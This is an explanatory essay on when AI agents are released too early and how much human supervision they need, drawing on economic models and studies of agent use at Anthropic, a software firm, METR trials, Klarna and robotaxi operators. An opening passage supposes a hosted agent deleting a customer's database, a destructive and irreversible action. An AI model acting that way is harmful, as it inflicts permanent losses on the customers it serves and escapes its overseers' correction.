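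An agent that runs on its developer's servers is especially easy to patch because one update can reach every customer at once. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) notes that a firm that hosts its software also bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the program themselves, which should leave the developer of a hosted agent with a larger share of the harm. But the agent acts inside the customer's systems, and although a patch can prevent further deletions, it can't restore a database the agent has already deleted. Selling first and fixing later is therefore sensible when faults waste a few minutes, but a poor approach when they cause permanent damage.

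### What might hold firms back

The argument that buyers reward reliable agents has some formal support. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells other firms access to its AI. Those firms lose money when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. In the invented example, if customers would pay an extra $40m for the better-tested agent, waiting would be worth $70m to the developer that bears 30% of the harm, so it would now wait even if delay cost $60m.

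Customers will pay that premium only if they can tell which agent is better tested, and they have little reason to pay for other people's safety. Reputation should therefore work well against common, visible faults and poorly against faults that are rare or that harm someone other than the customer.

A serious enough failure could also close the market for every firm, for example by provoking a ban, but a firm that helps prevent this gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a ban would cost each of five firms $1bn, and one firm's extra month of testing makes a ban one percentage point less likely. The expected saving is $10m for that firm and $40m for its rivals combined, so the firm gets only a fifth of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats an industry's reputation as this kind of collective-action problem and suggests that insurers could help solve it.

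Economists disagree about how much a shared disaster would restrain competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms every firm, regardless of who caused it. A firm that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so the loss cancels out when the firm compares going ahead with waiting, and even an enormous danger need not slow anyone down.

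Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), are more optimistic. Writing after the heads of several AI firms called for slower development, they ask when firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they hold back out of self-interest. At levels in between, either outcome is possible.

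The risk of disaster has to be quite high before the threat of shared losses discourages firms from racing. Two evenly matched firms that start level with safety research earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing only if the yearly rate of disaster is above (1 − g) × (α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race. If g is 0.6 and profits grow at 25% a year, the threshold is 0.1, or about one chance in ten of disaster each year. An ordinary fault in an office agent is very unlikely to pose that much risk to the whole industry. The threat of shared losses might delay an agent capable of serious cyberattacks, but it probably does little to delay most releases.

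Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide what they have built until they deploy it, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and his co-authors' result that information about rivals is dangerous, but the teams in that model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only affect how many precautions they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other slow down and do the same. Developers release products repeatedly, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, though they see little of one another's internal work.

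Competition may also lead firms to fix flaws faster after release. Arora, Forman and colleagues, in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), compared how quickly software firms fixed security flaws that they shared with different numbers of other firms. Firms facing more competition patched faster, and there was an effect even when the other firms sold different kinds of products. But Jo, in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024), found that web browser makers responded faster to flaws in more concentrated markets, although the benefit was smaller when one firm was very dominant. Faster patching helps customers, but it doesn't show that firms release at the right time. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a firm can release sooner because it can patch the product afterwards.

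*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early or too late. An advantage to being first can cause premature deployment, which is more likely when firms' technologies are closely related. But a firm may also wait so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments for free, and then too few firms enter. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the first firm keeps the customers it gains or mainly teaches its competitors what to avoid.

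Zhang and colleagues offer perhaps the most direct challenge to this view. They conclude that AI developers invest too little in better models, because buyers gain more from an improvement than rivals lose. In their main calculation, a small improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the developer. That calculation counts only buyers' benefits and firms' profits. The conclusion would reverse if the improvement also caused harm that the developer didn't pay for, and that harm exceeded 17% of the improvement's value to the developer. Whether the race is too fast or too slow therefore depends on the size of that harm, which they did not set out to measure.

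A developer can sometimes release a system to some people before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a system that could help both attackers and defenders of computer networks. Giving it to both at once may leave the defenders no better off, while giving it to the defenders first lets them repair weaknesses before attackers get the system. The best head start balances that protection against what is lost by delaying general release. This works when the developer can identify people who would use the time well, and it's less clear who they would be for an agent that files expenses.

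The case that developers release agents too soon is therefore strongest for rare, serious errors and for harm to people who aren't customers. It is weakest for frequent faults that buyers can see and developers can quickly fix.

### Where the two cases disagree on the facts

Both sides could accept the release condition and still disagree about the numbers that go into it. Six questions of fact divide them.

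1. **How much supervision do agents need?** If checking takes a minute or two, customers lose little by getting an agent early. If it uses up most of the time that the agent saves, the harm from poor reliability is large even when nothing goes badly wrong.
2. **Did developers foresee this work, and is it shrinking?** Customers may reasonably put up with a burden that falls with each new model. It is harder to defend a release if the developer expected a lasting burden and left customers to discover it.
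3. **Does supervision catch errors?** Early release relies on people or automated checks to stop what testing missed. If they miss it too, the errors reach people who had no chance to check.
4. **Do developers and users learn from incidents?** Iterative deployment is much easier to justify if the same kind of failure doesn't keep returning.
5. **Do rivals change release dates?** The models show why a firm might release sooner when a competitor is close, but not that any developer has done so. Two launches in the same week could be a coincidence.
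6. **Who pays?** In the invented example, a developer that bears 70% of the harm ignores a rival that would have hurried one that bears 30%. The real share depends on contracts, courts, insurance and whether customers leave, and it may differ greatly between a coding agent and one that answers the public.

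## How much human work agents take

Researchers have rarely timed people while they supervise agents. They usually estimate this time from computer logs, counts of reviewed code, or what workers remember about their week. The most detailed logs come from Anthropic, which has studied its own staff. The best evidence from outside the leading AI developers comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its programmers to double their output.

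### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. They concluded that human attention now limits how much the agents can get done.

According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the full study, the researchers had logs of AI use, measures of output, calendars, records of internal messages, a staff survey and 17 interviews. To calculate the ratio of agent hours to employee hours, they counted only sessions that an employee started and directed. If an agent gave parts of the job to other agents, they added up the hours of all of them. They left out waits of more than 30 minutes, but the total may still include some shorter ones. For employees, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. If the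 average employee works 50 hours, the ratio falls from 6 to 4.8.

Other choices make the ratio too low. It leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. It also averages over very different jobs, and in the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1.

The ratio measures how much agent work there is to supervise, but not how long supervising it takes. One agent that runs tests for six hours may need only one check at the end. Six agents that each work for an hour and ask a question every ten minutes will interrupt someone about 36 times.

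### Why waiting time is not working time

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. This figure measures how long agents sit idle, and several agents can wait for the same person at once, so it does not mean that each hour of agent work takes four hours of human work.

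Suppose a programmer keeps five agent sessions open for an hour, and each agent works for 12 minutes and waits for the other 48. The logs record five hours of session time, and four of those hours, or 80%, are waiting. But only one hour has passed for the programmer, and the logs would record the same 80% whether she spent all of it answering the agents in turn or answered them for ten minutes and then went to a meeting.

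Waiting time can also miss human work. If the programmer watches an agent while it runs, the logs show the agent working and no waiting time, although she is busy too. If she reads the finished document after closing the session, her reading isn't logged.

It's also unclear how much the waiting matters. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent wastes far less money than an idle employee, so a long wait is a problem mainly when somebody needs the result soon.

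Agents are bad at indicating when they urgently need a person's attention. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. The engineer has to look at every request to find the urgent ones, and the study has no separate figure for the time this takes.

### Too much to read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. They converted the output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of staff.

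| Staff | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The last row amounts to about 6.4 million words a week. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading agent output would get through roughly 2% of it.

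The estimate is far above the time people actually spend, because nobody needs to read everything agents write. Agents replace many lines of code minutes after writing them. But the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is for ordinary prose. Checking a contract or a payment program takes longer than that, because the person has to stop, look things up and run tests. The table shows roughly how selective supervisors have to be, and engineers have to be far more so than marketing staff.

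### Managing agents as a job

Anthropic calls the work of managing agents "meta-work". Examples include writing standing instructions for agents, building tools to monitor them and planning jobs for several agents at once. Some employees have built an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and some give their agents performance reviews. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%, according to Hochstein.

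These are shares of sessions, which can last from two minutes to most of a day, so an employee with 22% of sessions in meta-work could be spending 5% or 50% of the week on it. The classification is also rough. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, software sorted a sample of 2,000 chats based on a one-line summary of each.

Some meta-work also reduces later supervision. If an employee spends three hours writing instructions that save two minutes of briefing on every later task, the time saved equals the time spent after 90 tasks. Counting all three hours against the week in which they were worked would overstate how much human work the agents take.

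The staff survey offers weaker evidence of the same change. In April 2026, Anthropic asked employees an open question about how AI had changed their daily work. A fifth of the answers described a move "from actually doing work to managing Claudes", according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the extra time may have been spent deciding what the agents should do next, but the company had also tripled in size, which would lead to more meetings even without agents.

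### What adopters gained

The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The researchers compared each engineer's output with their own earlier output and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters added much more code after they started using agents. Token Runner quotes the researchers' cautions that more code isn't necessarily better code and that "tool adoption is not random". Engineers about to start a large project, for instance, might have adopted agents because of it.

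To judge quality, the researchers compared code that an agent wrote for an engineer with code that the same engineer wrote by hand, in the same month and the same folder. They found no difference in how often engineers later deleted the code or reverted it, which means undoing a change after it has joined the shared code. Comparing each engineer's own work removes differences in skill between engineers, but it doesn't account for how they choose jobs for agents, and they may choose the ones they expect to go well.

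Equal revert rates also don't show how much supervision the agents needed. The agents may write code as reliably as the engineers do, or the engineers may spend hours correcting the agents' code before merging it. In the earlier sum, revert rates are a rough guide to q, the share of outputs with an uncaught error. The study gives no figure for r, the review time, or for p × c, the time spent on corrections.

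Anthropic is also an unusual employer because its staff have early access to its models and know them well. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Anthropic sells the product it studied, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis because it published only aggregate figures.

### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and gave them a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

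The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused much, but not necessarily all, of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier work, and with coworkers in the same month, the gain from AI was about 1.5 times. They also checked whether developers had padded the count by splitting work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

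The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew only by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The company handled this mostly with automated reviewers. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

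Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to the amount of human review.

| For every 100 pull requests before the order | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, even though they reviewed a smaller share of the total. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. There were also more reviewers, so the average reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many changes as before, somewhat less than the doubling that He and colleagues report for all changes.

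The increase in hours was probably smaller still. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review with comments takes 30 minutes and a silent approval takes three. A reviewer who goes from ten silent approvals a month to 20, and still writes three reviews with comments, goes from two hours of reviewing to two and a half. The number of reviews rises by 77% and the time by 25%. The real increase in time could be larger or smaller, because He and colleagues had no record of reviewers' hours and a silent approval may follow half an hour of careful reading or none.

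The company's AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He and his colleagues interpret this as changes waiting in a queue for reviewers. As with the idle agents at Anthropic, a longer delay doesn't necessarily mean more work.

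The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely, but the study had no data on incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain. He and colleagues treat the company as a favourable case because it put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Most firms would probably gain less output, and it's hard to say whether their reviewers would have an easier time.

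### Timing the whole task

Controlled trials make up for the missing data on hours by timing a task from start to finish, with and without AI. This time includes briefing, reviewing and correcting, but not any cleanup months later. He et al. cite trials in which developers worked 21% to 56% faster with AI, and a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. With that slowdown, a task that takes an hour by hand takes about 71 minutes with AI, so briefing, checking and correcting took about 11 minutes more than the AI saved. That study used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than current agents, so it can't show how much supervision people do now.

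He and colleagues suggest that the age of the code explains part of the disagreement. At the company they studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimate was 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. Old code often contains undocumented decisions, which a programmer has to explain to the agent beforehand or check that it followed afterwards. This could account for the difference, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, and the study can't separate the two effects.

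A developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) gives a similar account of a long document. AI drafted 90 pages in 20 minutes, and the developer finished the document, including review, in two days instead of two weeks. If these were ordinary working days, the job got five times faster, and drafting took about 2% of the 16 hours. The rest went on review and whatever else the document needed. This is one person's recollection of what was presumably a memorable success.

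### A typical coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions. On average, each instruction led the agent to take around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and to produce 2,400 words of output. At 250 words a minute, reading the output from four such instructions would take about 38 minutes.

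People made about 70% of the planning decisions in these sessions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to build it. Much of the human effort in an interactive session therefore goes into briefing the agent and later redirecting it. Park and colleagues likewise observed programmers refining their plans before letting an agent start.

The amount of supervision also depends on the user. Anthropic had a model rate how well each user understood their task. An instruction from a novice typically produced about 600 words of output, and one from an expert about 3,200. Experts therefore get more out of each instruction but have five times as much to check, which takes about 13 minutes of reading instead of two and a half. They are also better placed to check it. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19%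 of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A firm that tests an agent with its best engineers could badly underestimate the trouble beginners will have.

None of this measures how long users spent reading or thinking between instructions. Anthropic says Claude Code users average 20 hours of use a week, but that total doesn't separate supervising from other activity. The sample also excludes sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use. People may brief those agents more thoroughly and check them only at the end or not at all.

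### Work passed on to colleagues

The logs record what the agent's user does, but someone else may have to check the output. In 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, researchers for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) heard about employees who used AI to produce long documents and left their colleagues to make sense of them.

虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes what some workers call a "Claude grenade". A heavy user of AI sends the IT department seven pages of machine-written instructions, or emails the whole company a text that Claude wrote. Sending the message takes seconds, but a recipient may need more than ten minutes to work out what the sender wants. If 50 people each spend 12 minutes on such an email, the company loses ten hours of work. The sender's records would show only a quick, successful session. Some recipients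 refuse to take part, including one who told colleagues in a group chat that he wouldn't read their AI emails.

Programs built by people who aren't programmers raise a similar problem. A quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never written code used Claude to make a program that monitors filtration rates. A former airport operations manager built software for tracking vehicles. Both programs seem useful, but somebody will have to maintain them when a sensor changes or their author leaves. The head of operations at a large law firm worked out the costs of building a recruitment dashboard this way and decided against it.

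It isn't always obvious which hours to count as supervision. Some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors learn the judgement they used to gain by writing drafts themselves. Part of the cost of having two lawyers check one draft is therefore training, which the firm would have had to pay for anyway.

The interviews show that some companies have to do this work, but not how common that is. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, so they probably included few people who had given up on AI agents.

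### What workers report

Surveys can cover many more occupations than logs can. Glean, which sells workplace AI software, estimates from a survey that workers spend 6.4 hours a week supervising AI. If that is accurate, supervision takes up 16% of a 40-hour week and is already a substantial part of many office jobs.

The figure comes from workers' own estimates, and people are poor at estimating time they spend in scattered pieces. Someone who checks an agent's work 30 times a week, for between two and 20 minutes each time, has to guess at the total. Glean, which sells AI tools, also benefits if customers think their current tools need a lot of attention.

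Workers may have reasons to misreport how much supervision agents need. 虎嗅网 reports that an executive in the Anthropic interviews found employees unwilling to admit how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. Employees might exaggerate the supervision if they fear being given extra work, or understate it if their employer rewards enthusiasm for AI.

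Even if the 6.4-hour figure were accurate, it would not show whether the agents were worth having, because they would save time on work that takes 20 hours by hand but lose time on work that takes five.

### Burden by kind of task

Three of these figures can't be averaged into a general rate because they are shares of different things. Glean's survey puts supervision at 16% of the working week, which includes time spent on other work. The other two figures are shares of the time a particular job would have taken by hand. The 90-page document took 20% of that time, nearly all of it after the draft was finished. Lijo's calculation from OpenAI's test of professional tasks, described earlier, puts review alone at over 25%.

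The best evidence comes from programming, where reviewers have done most of the extra checking. Companies can avoid some of this work by using automated tests to catch some faults, or by accepting changes that no person has read. Low review hours therefore don't by themselves show that an agent needs little supervision.

There is often no test to run on reports, contracts and financial forecasts. An investment chief in the Anthropic interviews found that an AI-written forecast rested on outdated assumptions, a fault that only an informed reader is likely to notice. Review probably takes a larger share of the time here than in programming, although the only numbers are Lijo's estimate and scattered recollections. The reviewer may also work in another department, so the employee who used the agent sees a saving that the company as a whole doesn't get.

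None of these studies gives a figure for the time people spend supervising agents that answer the public. If an employee had to read each reply before it went out, the company would lose most of the speed it wanted. It would instead have to check samples or wait for complaints, which leaves much of the work of finding errors to its customers.

For every kind of task, the largest gap is that none of these studies followed a set of agent tasks from briefing to final correction and timed everyone involved, including colleagues who received the output and whoever fixed errors that surfaced later. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, but it counted reviews rather than the time they took, and Anthropic's logs record what the agents did. For the earlier sum, the studies provide fair estimates of how much agents produce, some evidence on q for code, and only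 partial figures and recollections for b, r and c. They provide no estimate of L, the time lost to each error that escapes.

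## Whether the work was foreseen, and whether it shrinks

Companies that sell AI agents seldom publish forecasts of how much supervision the agents will need, so researchers can rarely compare expectations with results. The clearest comparison comes from a trial of experienced programmers. The others come from shops, customer service and robotaxis, and are weaker evidence because a checkout system or a car does a much narrower job than an office agent.

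### Programmers who expected to save time

The 19% slowdown mentioned earlier comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for forecasts expected savings of nearly 40%.

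Supervision explains part of the gap. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. On tasks where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and more time writing instructions and waiting for answers. For a job that takes an hour by hand and 71 minutes with AI, the review and cleanup take about six minutes.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results the following February. The table gives all the figures in minutes, for a task that takes an hour without AI.

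| | Minutes with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the first trial | 46 | |
| Programmers' estimate after the first trial | 48 | |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | 71 | 61–83 |
| Measured from August 2025, original programmers | 49 | 37–65 |
| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | 58 | 51–65 |

The programmers who came back may have reached roughly the saving they had originally expected, but both later ranges also include a small loss of time. METR thinks the later figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without it, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. A progress report, METR (2026), says that newer models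 speed programmers up materially. That conclusion depends partly on the people and tasks missing from the data, because the measured savings alone are too uncertain to support it.

Some participants also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. As more people work this way, trials that time one task at a time will reveal less about supervision.

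People's own estimates can't replace measurements. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked how AI tools had changed the value of people's work. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. They put the figure at 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 a year later. Work can become more valuable without getting faster, so both findings could be right. But METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered how badly the programmers in the trial had judged their own speed.

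### Checkouts and customer service

In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, customers pick up goods and leave while cameras and shelf sensors work out the bill. In April 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, while Amazon's internal target was 50. Assuming, for illustration, that each review took two minutes, people would have spent about 23 hours reviewing every 1,000 sales, compared with less than two hours at the target rate.

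Amazon disputed the report, saying that the staff mainly labelled video to train the system and checked only a small minority of purchases, when the system couldn't determine the bill with confidence. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a review. Labelling a video doesn't correct a bill, but Amazon still has to pay someone to do it. Amazon could hope to need less labelling as the system improved, but it would have to keep checking doubtful bills for as long as the system produced them. The reported figure would be a large forecasting error if most of the 700 reviews were checks, and a much smaller one if most were labelling.

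In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI customer service agent had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the agent as with human staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

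This was only a partial retreat, because Klarna kept the AI agent and later in 2025 raised its estimate of the agent's work to the equivalent of 853 staff. Klarna seems to have been roughly right about how many conversations the agent could take on, but wrong about whether its service would be good enough for all customers. Klarna's figures also leave out the people who supervise the agent by writing its instructions, reading samples of its conversations and dealing with customers it has misled. If 50 people did that work, the net saving would fall from 700 staff to 650, but Klarna did not give a number in its announcement.

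### How many people a robotaxi needs

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who help when a car can't handle a situation alone, such as a blocked road. There are better figures for them than for most office agents, because safety regulators and politicians take an interest.

Staffing figures for robotaxis depend heavily on which workers are counted. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars got remote help 2–4% of the time. Both staffing figures could be correct, since operations workers include people who do jobs other than remote assistance. For a fleet of 300 cars, the Times figure implies 450 operations workers, and Cruise's implies 15 to 20 remote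 assistants on duty.

Waymo, the largest American operator, disclosed in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They advise the cars' software but don't drive. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

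Waymo also said it provided over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride, including any time spent waiting for a request. That figure excludes the people who clean, charge and repair the cars, but it is still little human attention for a taxi ride.

It's also far less than some regulators expected. According to Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improving living conditions, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty. The rule was partly a response to fears about taxi drivers' jobs, so it wasn't purely a forecast of how much help the cars would need.

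The number of staff doesn't show how often the cars need help, which would be a better guide to their reliability. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies how often their cars need help, as one of 14 questions about remote assistance. Markey has since asked the federal road safety agency to investigate.

Waymo's figures show that supervision can shrink a great deal, but not that it will for office agents. Waymo tested its cars for years with a person behind the wheel, and every car does the same job under the same traffic laws. An office agent might prepare a tax return in the morning and a sales presentation in the afternoon, for a company whose rules the agent's developer has never seen.

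### What developers said about agents

Developers foresaw that people would have to check agents' work. When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025, it told users it was still essential to review all of the agent's code by hand. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched two months later, could browse websites and prepare spreadsheets and slides, and it asked for permission before taking consequential actions. But OpenAI did not estimate in either announcement how many hours the checking would take, so users had no forecast to compare with the time they actually spent.

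OpenAI did set a deadline for something more ambitious when it said in autumn 2025 that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, says the company has reached this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

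The same post reports that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the announcement, since human interns also need direction. But the definition doesn't limit how much direction the system may need. An agent that needs one correction a day and an agent that needs one every ten minutes could both qualify, though only the first would save a researcher much time.

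Customers therefore had fair warning that they would have to supervise agents, but not of how long it would take.

### Less help per task

By several measures, agents need less help with each task than they did a year ago. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises newer figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. They cover research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to agents, sorted by how long a person would have taken.

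| Time a person would take | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Of the shorter tasks, 77% needed help or failed in March, and 54% in October. Better agents probably explain part of the drop, but the mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that agents can handle. Better agents and better task selection both reduce supervision, but a customer who buys the same agent gets only the better agent immediately and has to learn which tasks to give it.

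The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A supervisor who relied on the overall rate would review the training-run checks more than necessary and the code too little.

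A task that an agent finishes unaided may still need checking. The researcher doesn't know in advance which 46 of the 100 tasks will succeed, and may have to read all 100 results to find out. In the earlier sum, the share of outputs that need correction, p, has fallen, but the review time, r, may not have changed.

Anthropic's staff drew the same distinction in an August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025). They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. Some took the phrase to mean work that needed no checking, while others may have included work that needed a light check. The responses weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer.

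The survey also found that most people saved time on the kinds of tasks they used Claude for, but some spent much more time on them because they had to debug and clean up Claude's code and work to understand code they hadn't written. One engineer estimated that at least 70% of their job had become reviewing and revising code.

Anthropic's usage records show a clearer improvement. Between February and August 2025, the average number of messages a person sent in a Claude Code session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Over the same months, the longest run of actions the agent took without human input more than doubled, to about 21. The tasks also became somewhat harder, as rated by software on a scale of one to five, so easier work doesn't explain the drop in messages.

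A year later, Anthropic was measuring something closer to full delegation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share, weighted by how long the work would take people, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. That was the only decision left to the engineer, but making it responsibly might require reading the whole repair.

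Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26%, and the measure can't be compared directly with the 2025 survey. Repeating the survey's question about full delegation would be more useful, particularly if Anthropic asked separately about work that nobody checks.

Freelance work is a harder test, because the jobs come from many trades. The *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

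Suppose a client needs an hour to examine each result. If 2.5% of results meet the standard, the client spends 40 hours examining results for each usable one. At 41.3%, that falls to less than two and a half hours. Supervision time per usable project has fallen by about 94%, even though the agent still fails more often than it succeeds.

But no sensible client would have delegated these projects at a success rate of 2.5%, so in practice nobody spent those 40 hours. At 41.3%, delegating some of the work starts to make sense, and clients begin to spend time supervising it.

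### More tasks, and harder ones

Supervision per task can therefore fall while total supervision rises. In the invented example below, a programmer has an agent that handles jobs that would take her an hour by hand. She then gets a better agent that can also handle jobs that would take her an eight-hour day.

| | Tasks a week | Supervision per task | Total supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, one-hour jobs | 10 | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
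| Better agent, the same jobs | 10 | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| Better agent, three times as many jobs | 30 | 12 minutes | 6 hours |
| The same, plus five day-long jobs at an hour each | 35 | 19 minutes on average | 11 hours |

If she changes nothing else, the better agent saves her three hours of supervision a week. If she uses it for everything it can do, the average time she spends supervising each task falls by more than a third, but her total supervision time more than doubles.

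She may be glad to do so. The work in the first row would have taken her ten hours by hand, and the work in the last would have taken 70. Each hour of work the agent takes over now requires about nine minutes of her supervision instead of 30. But her time is limited, and some of the extra work may not be worth much. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. It included useful tests and documentation, but also tools that were just nice to have. Supervising this extra work adds to people's total hours because it doesn't replace anything they used to spend time on.

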